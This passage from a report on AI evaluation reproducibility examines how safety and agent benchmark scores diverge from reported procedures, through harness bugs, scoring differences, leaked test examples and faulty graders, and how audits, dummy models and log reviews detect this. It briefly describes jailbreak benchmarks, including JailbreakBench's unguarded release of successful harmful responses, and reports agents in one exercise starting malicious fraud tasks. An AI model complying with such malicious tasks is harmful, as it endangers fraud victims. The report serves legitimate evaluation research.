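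A setting has the same effect on the score whether the report misstates it or leaves it out. These experiments can therefore estimate how much a score would change if the procedure diverged from the report, but audits are needed to find out how often that happens.

A configuration error in Gringras's study is a real example. It applied a limit of 1,024 tokens to all answers, although he had registered that limit only for direct answers and 2,048 for scaffolded ones. On the over-refusal questions, 695 of the 1,656 Gemini responses with detailed logs ended in a call of at least 1,000 tokens, so the limit may have cut many of them short. A limit of 1,024 tokens is an ordinary choice, but readers can recognise it as a divergence here because Gringras published the intended limit in advance and then disclosed the error.

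Mistakes can also shift results as much as the widest range of legitimate choices. A review of the SafetyRepro code found eight bugs, which Li and colleagues fixed before producing their final results. The most serious one cut off the end of long prompts, so the model received the worked examples without the question. Correcting the bugs changed the average score by less than two points at each number of worked examples, but one individual result moved by 50.6 points, which a check of the averages alone could easily have missed.

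Selective reporting is harder to detect than a bug or an omission. An evaluator could try all 48 XSTest configurations, choose the one that puts a favoured model first and describe it accurately. The report would match the code, and anyone who re-ran the code would probably get a similar score. Li and colleagues propose a disclosure card that lists the settings and the range of scores under other configurations, but they concede that evaluators could still choose which configurations to include. To detect the selection, an outsider would need a record of the discarded runs or a plan the evaluator fixed before seeing any results.

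## Attempts by outsiders to run or rebuild published evaluations

An outsider can check a published score by re-running the original harness to get new outputs, or by writing new code from the reported procedure (a re-implementation). Either attempt can fail before it produces a score, because the released code may not run or the written description may leave out too much for anyone to rebuild the test.

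### Whether the code runs

In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to run the code for 31 safety benchmarks whose papers appeared between November 2022 and November 2024. The benchmarks cover jailbreaks, hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact) and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads, such as a web page). Two doctoral researchers, one junior and one senior, independently followed each installation guide and ran the example scripts, giving up if nothing worked after four hours. When their results differed, the team recorded the better one. The work took more than 220 hours.

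The team reported that 39% of the repositories (the online folders that hold a project's code) ran without modification and that 16% had flawless installation guides. Both figures are shares of all 31 benchmarks, including some with no code. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Result | Benchmarks | Share of all 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Example scripts ran as released | 12 | 39% |
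| Example scripts ran after changes | 9 | 29% |
| Example scripts did not run | 3 | 10% |
| No public code | 7 | 23% |

Half of the 24 benchmarks with code therefore ran as released. The 61% of repositories that Chu and colleagues report as needing modification includes every benchmark outside the first row, even the seven with no code. Only five of the 24 had flawless installation guides. The most common obstacles were mismatched versions of software libraries and scripts that used file paths that didn't exist.

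A repository counted as running if an example script finished. The team didn't compare the resulting scores with the published ones, so a repository that works at the first attempt could still contain any of the divergences found in the cybersecurity audit. Broken code isn't evidence against a published score either, because a script that worked when its developers ran it can fail a year later after someone else updates a library.

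Chu and colleagues found no significant improvement in runnability over the period they studied. Benchmarks whose code ran unmodified had more citations per day than benchmarks without code, so working code may help a benchmark get cited. But the best-known authors also attracted more citations, and the study can't separate the two effects.

### Repairs that create different versions of a test

When a script is broken, each user has to repair it, and two users can repair it differently. Chu and colleagues found such breakage in benchmarks that use OpenAI's Python library, which many programs use to send requests to the company's models. Version 1.0 of the library changed the form of those requests. Of the 27 benchmarks with public repositories, 21 used the library, and six of these had problems with the change. Four used the old form without specifying the library version they needed. The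 other two mixed the old and new forms, so no single version could run them.

One tester followed OpenAI's migration guide and rewrote the requests. The other wrote code that translated between the old and new forms, or altered the library. Both got the benchmarks running, but with slightly different harnesses. If both had published scores, they could truthfully have named the same benchmark, and readers would not have known about the repairs.

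The team didn't measure whether the repairs changed any scores. It cites user reports that different versions of the library can return different responses to the same prompt, but these reports are weak evidence. A repair that only changes how a request reaches the model might have no effect. The greater risk is that it also changes something less obvious, such as how the code handles failed requests. If one tester's code retries after an error while another's passes an empty string to the scorer, their scores could differ, because some scorers would count the empty string as harmful compliance.

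A second case in the study is JailbreakBench, a widely cited jailbreak test that published 1,803 model responses to attacks and marked 940 of them as successful. The responses include phishing instructions and other harmful text, stored in plain files with no warning or access control. Chu and colleagues consider this an unguarded resource for attackers, but the same files also let outsiders re-score the test.

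Controlled access would preserve much of that benefit. The Canadian AI Safety Institute has proposed a similar approach, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It recommends that evaluators be as open as possible about their methods but withhold details that would help people misuse a model or would reveal test items.

### What benchmark papers leave out

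Someone without working code needs a detailed description to rebuild an evaluation. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) examined eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks and four that introduced older, static tests such as MMLU. It scored each paper on five fields: the exact version of the benchmark, the harness, the inference settings, the cost and a breakdown of failures. A field earned 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none. The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the static-test papers averaged 0.66.

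The harness field, which didn't apply to the static tests, raised the agent papers' average. They averaged 0.44 on it, and without it their overall average would fall to 0.36. These figures, from Moghadasi and Ghaderi's own table, contradict their suggestion that the field lowered the average. The gap between the agent and static papers comes from the fields for benchmark version, cost and breakdown of failures. On inference settings, which affect an evaluation's score more directly than cost does, the agent papers did slightly better than the static ones (0.56 versus 0.50).

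None of the eight agent papers identified its test environment by a digest, a fingerprint calculated from the environment's contents. Some instead gave a tag, a label that a developer can later attach to a different environment. An outsider who follows the instructions exactly may therefore download a different environment from the one the original team used.

The averages are rough because one person scored every paper in a single pass and didn't always apply the rules consistently. Under the rules, a paper scores 1 for disclosing its sampling settings if it names the decoding method and the number of attempts per task. The paper on SWE-bench gave both but scored 0.5 because it did not name the software that ran one of the models. The paper on AgentBench, a set of tasks in eight environments, left out the same detail and scored 1. For two of the agent papers, the rater worked from abstracts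 and repositories because the web versions of the full texts failed to load, and so may have missed some details.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi found many omissions but no false statements. They ran no code, so this is only weak evidence that there were no false statements.

### The MMLU dispute of 2023

Missing details caused a public dispute in 2023 over scores on MMLU. Hugging Face ran a leaderboard of open models, and users noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored far lower there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the difference to the code. Meta's researchers had adapted the original MMLU code from the University of California, Berkeley, while the leaderboard used EleutherAI's harness. Hugging Face ran both, along with Stanford's HELM, on the same models:

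| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

The prompts differed slightly. In the original code and HELM, they began with a line naming the subject, which EleutherAI's harness left out. It also put the word "Choices" before the options. All three normally showed the model five worked examples before the question.

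The scoring differed more:

- The original code used log-probability scoring on the letters A, B, C and D. It ignored every other token, so a model could earn a mark even if it was more likely to write something else.
- HELM took the model's most likely next token from its whole vocabulary and gave a mark only if that token was the correct letter.
- EleutherAI's harness compared the probabilities of the four complete answers, each made up of the letter and the text after it.

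The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so longer answers tend to have lower probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a five-token answer has a probability of about 3% and a ten-token answer about 0.1%. A harness can correct for this by averaging over the tokens.

Hugging Face didn't test the prompt and the scoring rule separately, but scoring is the more likely cause of the gap. HELM's prompt and scoring rule both differed from the original's, yet the two sets of scores were within about 2.5 points of each other for all eight models that Hugging Face tested. Scoring complete answers was the most distinctive feature of EleutherAI's harness. With that harness, LLaMA-65B scored about 15 points lower than with the original and Falcon-40B ranked first, while GPT-NeoX-20B, which had been close to the 25% expected from guessing, scored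 seven points higher.

Volunteers resolved the dispute by changing the EleutherAI harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face began re-running every model on the leaderboard. This made the scores comparable but didn't establish that the original code was a better test of knowledge. Hugging Face noted that comparing only the four letters may help weaker models too much. The leaderboard and the paper had used the same name for two different measurements, and no one found that Meta had misreported its scores.

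### How Inspect Evals accepts a re-implementation

Public libraries of evaluations now try to catch such differences before they publish a test. One of them, Inspect Evals, which UK AISI created with the non-profits Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute, contains re-implementations for UK AISI's Inspect software. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes the library's first eight months, during which it grew to more than 70 evaluations.

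Volunteers do much of the work in five-week groups. Each volunteer first writes a plan that covers the method, the scoring and how to verify the result. A project manager and another volunteer review the plan. The volunteers then work in pairs and check each other's code on part of the data. Automated tests check the basic functions, and people read the logs to make sure a leading model or a human can complete the tasks. This can reveal failures that seem to come from a weak model but are caused by a broken tool.

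Contributors also compare the new score with a reference result, usually from the original evaluation. They must investigate any difference of more than 5%. Abbas and colleagues don't specify whether this means 5 percentage points or 5% of the reference score. If the reference score is 40%, the range that needs no investigation is 35% to 45% under the first reading and 38% to 42% under the second.

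Contributors should run the full dataset when they can, but to save money they often use a random sample, capped at $100 or 10–20% of the data. With a sample that small, chance alone can push a score past the accepted limit for scores or hide a real error. Agent tests are harder still, because a model may fail every task in the sample. Contributors then have to check the logs to make sure it isn't failing for a reason they could easily fix.

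Abbas and colleagues report that mismatches are "fairly common" because the original developers often don't publish the exact model configuration, such as the temperature or the service they used to access the model. The team also encountered incomplete documentation and bugs in the original code. Any of these problems can prevent a correct re-implementation from reproducing the published results.

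This may tempt contributors to use the reference score as a guide, which is risky. A contributor who doesn't know the original temperature might try several values until the scores match. If the new code also has a bug, the chosen temperature could offset it, and the evaluation would pass with both the bug and the wrong temperature. Reading the logs offers some protection because it doesn't depend on the reference score.

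Re-implementing a benchmark can also expose rules that were easy to miss in the original. MACHIAVELLI measures how often an agent behaves unethically while pursuing goals in text adventure games. When a model doesn't give a readable choice, the original code chooses an action at random. The programmer who rebuilt the benchmark for Inspect found no mention of this rule in the paper. Scores are scaled so that an agent acting at random gets 100, and lower scores mean better behaviour. A model that never gave a readable choice would therefore score about 100 and seem to behave badly, even though the code had made all its choices. If the paper does omit the rule, this is an unspecified field. How often the rule affected the published results is unknown.

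### Joint tests by government institutes

Teams that work together can compare their code and logs as well as their scores. Government AI institutes have done this through an international network, which began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and now uses the name NAAIMES. The first exercise was the one that led Gringras to study scaffolds. Its results are in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. In October and November 2024, teams from the US, the UK and Singapore tested Llama-3.1 405B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer:

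| Team | GSM8K, accuracy | SQuAD2.0, F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2% (first result: 89.9%) | 77.5% |
| UK | 94.8% | 73.3% |
| US | 96.4% | 82.7% |

All three teams gave the model eight worked examples on GSM8K and had it reason before answering. The US and Singapore teams used the same examples, but their first scores were 6.5 points apart. The teams traced the gap to output parsing and token limits by sharing their code and outputs and reading the transcripts together. Singapore's corrected score was within 0.2 points of the US score.

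On SQuAD2.0, the teams had deliberately used different prompts. The US team had the model reason before answering and spent extra time optimising detailed instructions, while the other two used basic instructions without reasoning. The US team's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 9.4 points higher than the UK's. This gap was larger than the first one on GSM8K, even though no team had made a mistake. Without the teams' notes on their prompts, an outsider could easily have suspected a bug.

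The joint debugging could have missed an error that all three teams shared, because teams look hardest for errors when their scores disagree. If all three had set the same low token limit, their scores might have matched at around 90% and given them no reason to look.

Later exercises were broader but were a weaker check on whether separate teams get the same result. Singapore, Japan and the UK led one on how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The third exercise tested agents, and the network published the results in July 2025 (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). The full report is *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

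One part of the third exercise measured fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. Singapore ran the main tests, and the other institutes mostly translated tasks and labelled the results, so this part checked the scoring more than the running of the harness. Depending on the language, the human labels differed from one judge model's in 15–36% of cases and from the other's in 23–41%. The judges were usually more lenient. For example, some passed an agent that had begun a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, which the human labellers counted as partial compliance.

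The people who labelled the results could also mark a run as impossible to assess, for example after a technical failure. The published formula for the pass rate divides the number of safe runs by the total number of tasks, so these runs lower the rate even though nobody judged them unsafe. The report gives two pass rates for the same model in English, 57.1% in the section on Farsi and 60% in the section on French. It doesn't explain the difference, which could arise if one section left the unassessable runs out of the total.

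#### Faults in the cybersecurity tasks

The UK, the EU and Australia ran the third exercise's hacking tests. They agreed on baseline settings for two open models (a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens) and then varied those settings. The tasks came from Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level tasks, and InterCode, from which they used 79 easier ones.

The transcripts revealed faults that were not visible in the scores. The prompt for one InterCode task gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another task, both models failed all ten attempts, and a transcript showed a model failing to download a file from the internet. The researchers could open the file in an ordinary browser, so the test environment was probably blocking it. Under METR's guidelines, this would count as a spurious failure.

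A keyword search found signs of such problems in 13% of one model's failed InterCode attempts and 40% of the other's. The environment did not necessarily cause all of these failures, because a model can work around an error and then fail for another reason. Seah and colleagues also believe that the affected tasks were still solvable. But the true success rates were probably somewhat higher than measured.

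The institutes also deliberately created a mismatch by removing some of the models' tools but leaving them in the instructions. The statistical analysis found no significant effect on success, because the models usually found another way to run the same commands. But on InterCode, removing the tool for running Python code multiplied one model's token use by 13 and the other's by 120. A team that compared only scores could therefore have missed the missing tool, which token counts would have revealed.

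The report also contains a simpler error. In the results, higher temperatures reduce the success of Model E and have little effect on Model F, but the summary of key findings swaps the two models. A reader could find this error by comparing the summary with the results, without re-running the evaluation.

The network's first guidance for evaluators followed in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that evaluators always use the same scoring criteria and graders when they compare models. It allows prompts and settings to vary when the aim is to find the most each model can do. It also recommends that evaluators who adjust a test repeatedly record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. That record would have explained the SQuAD2.0 gap immediately. But the guidance doesn't cover refusal tests, agent tests or tests of how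 a model tends to behave, which include many of the evaluations that matter most for safety. The network plans to focus particularly on agents next.

### What a match or a mismatch can establish

Reproducing a published score is good evidence that the score is right, but often poor evidence that the evaluation followed the reported procedure. Epoch AI compared four software packages that run GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The packages used different prompts, and their default temperatures ranged from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with OpenAI's gpt-oss model, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread consistent with random variation. It also found that developers' published GPQA-Diamond scores match independent results. An outsider who got 77% couldn't tell from that score which prompt or temperature the developer had used.

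A matching score is stronger evidence that the developer used the reported setting when that setting has a large effect on scores. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold altered GPT-5's score by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model, by up to 15%. If an outsider rebuilds the reported scaffold and gets the published score, that is some evidence that the developer used a similar one, but not proof, because a weaker scaffold with more attempts per task could produce the same score.

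A mismatch doesn't show which side made a mistake, and the fault may lie with a company that neither side controls. Epoch AI ran the same open models through different hosting services and found that some returned empty or shortened replies or enforced lower output limits than they advertised. In one case, Amazon's service didn't receive the setting for how much gpt-oss should reason, so the low, medium and high settings all performed the same. An outsider could set up a reported procedure exactly, unknowingly run a different one because of the hosting service, and wrongly accuse the original evaluator of departing from its report.

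Agreement between two results is weakest as evidence when both depend on the same code. In early 2026, METR introduced Time Horizon 1.1, which applies its original method to a larger set of tasks and, according to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, drops some flawed ones. Producing the new estimates didn't reveal the accidental penalty, because the fitting code still contained it. Someone who had written new fitting code from the published formula would have got lower horizons for the strongest models from the same data.

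## Finding divergences from papers, code, control tests and logs

Rerunning an evaluation can mean paying for all of it again, and the new score can match the reported one even if the original run diverged from the paper's description. An auditor can also look for divergences directly by comparing the paper with the code, testing the harness on made-up replies whose correct score is obvious, or reading the logs of the original run. Language models now do much of this reading, and researchers have begun to measure how much they miss.

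### Comparing a paper with its code

*SCICOQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) tests whether language models can spot mismatches between scientific papers and their code. Only 92 of its 635 examples are real. GPT-5 created the other 543 by making small changes to the code of 204 projects so that it no longer matched the papers.

The real examples came from user reports and reproduction papers. Baumgärtner and Gurevych gathered 10,636 user reports of all kinds from the web pages of 1,890 code repositories, where users sometimes report a mismatch. A small language model picked out 232 candidates, and 59 of them passed a manual check. Another 65 came from 171 papers in which researchers had tried to reproduce someone else's work. Two language models then checked these 124 against the papers and the code, a person settled their disagreements, and 92 remained. Someone had already noticed all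 92, so they are probably easier to find than the average mismatch.

The dataset has three types of discrepancy:

- In a difference, the code does something other than what the paper describes.
- In a code omission, the code lacks a step that the paper describes.
- In a paper omission, the code includes an important step that the paper leaves out.

A difference between the paper and the released code is a divergence if that code produced the results. If the code lacks a step that the paper describes, that is a divergence only if the original run lacked the step too, since the researchers may have released incomplete code. A detail that the paper omits is an unspecified field.

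Baumgärtner and Gurevych gave 22 models each paper with its code and asked them to list the discrepancies. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, each found 43 of the 92 real discrepancies (46.7%). The models found code omissions most often and paper omissions least often.

Paper omissions are the hardest for the model to find because it can't search the code for a step that the paper doesn't describe. It has to go through the code and decide, for each detail, whether the paper should have mentioned it. Most details, such as a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, don't belong in a paper. The code is also longer than the papers, with a median of about 39,000 tokens against 14,000. This weakness matters for evaluations because, in the cybersecurity audit, the documentation left 36 of the 44 problem settings undefined.

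False alarms were less of a problem. Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked 224 discrepancies that the models had reported in 20 papers but that weren't in the dataset. Of these, 94% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro were real, as were 86% from GPT-5 and 67% from the much smaller GPT-OSS 20B. Adding the significant ones to the original list brought the total for the 20 papers to 129, more than six each, of which each model had found between 41% and 56%. The true share is probably lower, because the list still lacks any discrepancy that everyone missed. Six per paper isn't a typical rate, since all 20 papers came from the set with known discrepancies.

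The 46.7% is only a rough guide to how well a model would audit an evaluation harness. About half of the real discrepancies concern an algorithm or a loss function. The dataset also excludes ordinary bugs and wrong default settings that a user can change to match the paper, though both can alter an evaluation score. For example, it would exclude the bug that removed the question from some prompts in the SafetyRepro experiments, and a script that defaults to greedy decoding but has an option for the reported temperature.

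### Searching in both directions

In *Dude*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the low detection rate to models searching only from the paper to the code. Their system, also called Dude, divides the work among several agents and searches in both directions.

In the search from paper to code, one agent extracts claims from the paper and another looks for the code that implements them. A general claim can fit several implementations, so the second agent may assume one and report a mismatch when the code uses another. To prevent this, two more agents review the result for up to two rounds. One rewrites the claim more precisely, using only the paper's text, and the other checks the code again.

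In the search from code to paper, one agent picks out notable parts of the code, and another looks for them in the paper. This could produce too many trivial reports, so Dude filters twice. The first filter uses general notes on which kinds of code matter, and the second uses the paper's subject. For example, code that stores a model's weights as 8-bit numbers is essential to a paper about compressing models but trivial in one about a new model design.

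Liu and colleagues tested Dude and simpler methods on the 92 real discrepancies. These are the results with GPT-5.4, with counts worked out from the published percentages:

| Method | Discrepancies found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One model, ordinary prompt | 54 (58.7%) | 5 |
| One model, told to search both ways | 59 (64.1%) | 11 |
| Several agents searching both ways, without Dude's safeguards | 69 (75.0%) | 24 |
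| Dude | 74 (80.4%) | 5 |

Valid discrepancies that were missing from the dataset counted neither for nor against a method, so they are not included in the false alarms. Most of the gain comes from searching in both directions, and the safeguards remove most of the false alarms that this causes. Averaged across four models, Dude's gain was largest on paper omissions, at 28.5 percentage points.

GPT-5.4 alone scored 12 points higher than the best models in the original study, but some of that gap may come from a change of judge. Liu and colleagues used a different judge model to decide which reports matched the dataset, and a more lenient judge would raise the score. The comparison between GPT-5.4 alone and Dude is more reliable because the same judge marked both. Companies have since released stronger models than any in these tests, and those would probably find more divergences.

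On 20 recent conference papers outside the dataset, Dude reported 45 valid discrepancies and 3 invalid ones, while GPT-5.4 alone reported 29 valid and 3 invalid. Nobody has a complete list of the discrepancies in those papers, so the number Dude missed is unknown.

The paper on Dude itself contains a small mismatch. One table gives F1 scores of 0.9367 for Dude with GPT-5.4 and 0.9324 with DeepSeek V4, but the main results list those figures as precision and give F1 scores of 0.8655 and 0.8313. The table is probably mislabelled. A reader can find the mismatch by comparing the two tables, without opening the code.

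### Checking task files and graders

An agent benchmark has more files that can contradict one another, typically an instruction, a reference solution, a scorer and an environment for each task. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchGuard, which has a language model check all four for inconsistencies.

Tu and colleagues first used it on ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that nine subject experts had helped to check. They found 12 defects, all of which the benchmark's developers confirmed. In one task, the reference solution read a different data file from the one named in the instruction. Another task asked for a list of drugs in SMILES, a text notation for molecular structure, but the scorer searched the list for the drug name "Foscarnet", so a model that followed the instruction would have failed.

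These 12 can't show how many defects BenchGuard misses, because the list came from BenchGuard's own audit. BIXBench, a set of bioinformatics tasks, provides a better test because independent experts had revised 17 of 50 tasks there. Tu and colleagues divided the revisions into 24 issues. Five models together identified 20 of these (83.3%), at a total cost of $14.38. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, identified 13 (54.2%). The combined total depends on the judge that compared the reports with the experts' revisions, and was 19 or 17 with two other judges.

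Pooling five models also means reading every report from all five. The models produced 383 reports on BIXBench, and 272 matched none of the experts' issues. Tu and colleagues sorted these 272 in under an hour. They judged 204 to be generic complaints, disputes over defensible choices or requests for information that the harness already supplied, and another 44 to be useful but minor clarifications. The remaining 24 pointed to probable defects in five tasks. In one of those tasks, the reference solution silently dropped two samples. All five models reported this, but the experts had not recorded it.

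In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. In their system, Auto Benchmark Audit, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 searches each task's files for problems. It reported at least one major issue in 25.7% of the tasks. Major issues include instructions so unclear that even an expert couldn't tell what would pass, and scorers that test for the wrong thing.

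The rate was highest for safety and alignment benchmarks, at 42.2% of 3,900 tasks, but it varied widely among them. The audit flagged 176 of 200 tasks in SeCodePLT, which tests the security of AI-written code, and 8 of 110 in OS-Harm, which tests agents that operate a computer.

Some of these findings are wrong. When Wang and colleagues manually reviewed 56 major issues from 12 prominent benchmarks, they fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. If 73% held everywhere and every flagged task had only one issue, the overall rate would fall from 25.7% to about 19%. The audit also misses issues, and counting those would raise the rate. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, had independently proposed fixes for 21 issues, and a version of the audit that could also read agents' transcripts fully identified 14 of them.

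Neither BenchGuard's counts nor the 25.7% is a rate of divergence. Both tools compare a task's files with one another, and neither checks a published account of how an evaluator produced a score. If the instruction counts as part of the reported procedure, because it states what the task requires, the defects fall into all three classes:

| Defect | Benchmark | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and reference solution use different data files | ScienceAgentBench | Divergence |
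| Instruction asks for SMILES; scorer looks for a drug name | ScienceAgentBench | Divergence |
| Instruction doesn't specify the method of analysis | ScienceAgentBench | Unspecified field |
| Reference solution drops two samples without notice | BIXBench | Unspecified field |
| Answer key treats a gene as protein-coding when it is not | BIXBench | Faithful fault |
| Instruction contains an impossible requirement | ScienceAgentBench | Faithful fault |

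Missing information again outnumbers contradictions. Of the 24 issues that the experts corrected in BIXBench, 21 were underspecified instructions.

The effect on scores can be modest. ScienceAgentBench's developers later released a repaired version, and five published scores for small Qwen models changed by between −1.9 and +2.0 points. Only one fell, which suggests that the old version had scored that model too high.

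### Control tests with known results

An auditor who suspects from reading the code that a scorer is wrong can prove it by running the scorer on a case with a known answer. A unit test does this for one part of a program. The auditor writes a few replies, marks them by hand according to the reported rule, and checks whether the scorer gives the same marks.

The most useful replies for testing a scorer are those that are hard to score. For a refusal test, they might include a refusal without any of the usual phrases, an apology followed by real instructions, an empty reply, an error message from the model's hosting service and a reply that stops mid-sentence. For a numerical test, they should include the right number rounded differently and the right number with the wrong sign. BenchGuard's reports suggest that the scorer for one BIXBench task removes minus signs before comparing answers.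 Running that scorer on a correct answer with its sign reversed would show whether it does.

Another simple check is to run the reference solution through the scorer, which should give it full marks. But this check can't reveal a mistake that the solution and the scorer share. For example, ScienceAgentBench compares an agent's output with the reference solution's output, so a reference solution that reads the wrong file still passes.

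A dummy model tests the whole harness at once. It is a short program that takes the model's place and returns fixed replies. Typical dummies always refuse, always comply or return nothing, and they cost very little to run.

In an invented example, a report defines the harmful-compliance rate as the number of compliant replies divided by all 200 requests. The code drops empty replies before it divides. Four dummies give these results:

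| Dummy | Correct rate | Rate from the code |
|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | 0 / 200 = 0% | 0 / 200 = 0% |
| Always complies | 200 / 200 = 100% | 200 / 200 = 100% |
| Returns nothing | 0 / 200 = 0% | 0 / 0, undefined |
| Complies with 50, refuses 50 and returns nothing for 100 | 50 / 200 = 25% | 50 / 100 = 50% |

The dummies that always refuse or always comply don't reveal the fault, because they give no blank replies for the code to drop. The empty dummy makes the code divide zero by zero, which would normally cause an error, but programmers often guard against such errors by returning zero, which is the right answer here. The mixed dummy reveals the fault with or without this guard. It also helps identify the cause, because a harness that counted every reply other than a refusal as compliance would report 75%.

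The same fault would be hard to notice with a model that rarely returned blanks. If the model complied with 50 requests and left only four blank, the code would report 25.5% instead of 25%. The error would be large only for a model that often returned nothing.

Dummies can also show when a good score means very little. On the BBQ bias test, a dummy that returned empty answers would have received the same perfect score of zero that misled Anthropic's staff.

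A dummy model that saves everything it receives can check what the harness sends. It would have revealed the missing question in the SafetyRepro prompts. It can also show whether the harness sends the reported temperature, but not whether a hosting service applies it.

Statistical code needs a different kind of dummy, namely simulated data with a known answer. To check METR's fitting code, an auditor could simulate the results of many models with a true time horizon of ten hours and see whether the code returns ten hours on average. The version with the accidental penalty would have tended to overestimate the horizons of models that pass most of the tasks.

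The main weakness of control tests is that they expose only the faults that the invented replies trigger. A dummy model that answers in one line would not have triggered the RedSage-Bench stop sequence, which cut off a model that reasoned before answering. Control tests also can't detect weak elicitation or test items that leaked into the training data. If the code faithfully implements a flawed rule, it will pass when the auditor derives the expected results from that same rule. The results apply only to the version of the code tested, which may not be the version that produced the published score.

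### Reading the logs

Logs come from the original run, so they can show what the harness did when it produced the published score. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording everything the agent received, each step it took, its final answer, and what the scorer received and decided. An auditor can use that record to make several fairly mechanical checks.

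The most basic check is to read the exact prompt after the harness has filled in the template and added the chat formatting. The auditor can confirm that the prompt contains the question, compare its wording with the report, and search it for text from other test items. The auditor also needs to check the settings. A log should record the temperature, length limit and model version sent with each request, because a copy of the configuration file would miss any value that the code changed later.

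The share of unreadable answers limits how far off a score could be. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and 250 wrongly, and the extractor can't read the other 150. The score is 60% if all the unreadable answers were wrong and 75% if they were all right. If a report gives only 71%, the score on readable answers, readers can't work out that range. Error messages should also be counted as unreadable, which in the SecEval run with GPT-5.4 would have covered all 2,189 answers.

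To find truncated outputs, an auditor can count the replies that end exactly at the length limit. Many hosting services also report why generation stopped. Many replies at the limit suggest that the harness cut the model off, although a model stuck in a loop would also produce them.

#### The leak in TAU-bench

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports a serious fault found this way. The team tested nine models on nine agent benchmarks in 21,730 runs, for about $40,000, and kept the logs. They then used Docent, a tool that uses language models to search transcripts for behaviour the user describes.

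One benchmark was the airline part of TAU-bench, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated customer. Its official repository included an agent whose prompt contained worked examples. The log analysis showed that some of these examples were benchmark tasks, so the agent had already seen test material. Kapoor and colleagues had to discard that agent's results after paying for the runs. Searching the first prompt for text from the test set would probably have caught the leak much earlier.

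The agent followed its code, so whether this was a divergence depends on how the procedure was described. A report would have been false if it had described the examples as separate from the test, but accurate if it had stated only that the agent received examples. The score would have been unreliable in either case.

The logs also revealed conflicting instructions in runs of AssistantBench, a test of web research. Under the benchmark's instructions, agents were to return an empty answer if they couldn't find the information, but under the scaffold's, they were to return an answer anyway and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models therefore returned an explanation of why they had no answer, which the scorer treated as an answer. Either instruction would have been reasonable alone, and someone who read only the benchmark's files would not have seen the conflict.

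Kapoor and colleagues also found obstacles such as crashed browsers and missing files in roughly 40% of failed tasks across three benchmarks, though they didn't necessarily cause the failures.

#### Broken tasks and doubled scores

Kirgis and colleagues later examined the same airline test more closely, using results from 13 models. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, or that stronger models failed more often than weaker ones. Two language models then judged from the logs whether a failed answer should have passed, and the researchers checked the results by hand. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the expected actions conflicted with the airline policy the agent had to follow. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

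Without those tasks, the average score, which is the chance that an agent succeeds at a task in all of five attempts, rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Kirgis and colleagues concluded that the original test had hidden about half of the agents' ability, but the scores support a weaker conclusion. A score of 20.8% on 50 tasks is equivalent to 10.4 successes, and 40.0% on 25 tasks is equivalent to 10. The removed tasks had therefore contributed almost nothing, so removing that half of the test nearly doubled the score. This is what one would expect if the tasks were impossible. It isn't evidence that the agents would pass 40% of them after a repair, since the broken tasks might also have been harder.

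#### What logs add, and how they mislead

Logs can reveal faults that the task files don't. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the share of tasks in which the auditor flagged major issues rose by 8.5 percentage points when it could also read transcripts of agents' attempts. The researchers checked a sample of 25 such issues from SWE-bench Verified and fully confirmed 23 of them.

Searching logs can also produce errors. A language model may misread a transcript or accept the tested model's explanation of what happened. Kirgis and colleagues recommend having people check a sample of the labels, preferably on transcripts that weren't used to write the search instructions. They also recommend comparing the labels with the results. If almost all the shortcuts occurred in failed runs, they can't have raised the score much. A search also covers only the logs that someone includes, and Anthropic's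 first transcript scan missed a whole set of runs.

### Access, false alarms and blind spots

The methods suit different auditors, partly because they need different material:

| Method | What it needs | False alarms | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing paper and code | The paper and the released code | Few with the best systems, many from a two-way search without filters | Whether the published run used the released code and settings |
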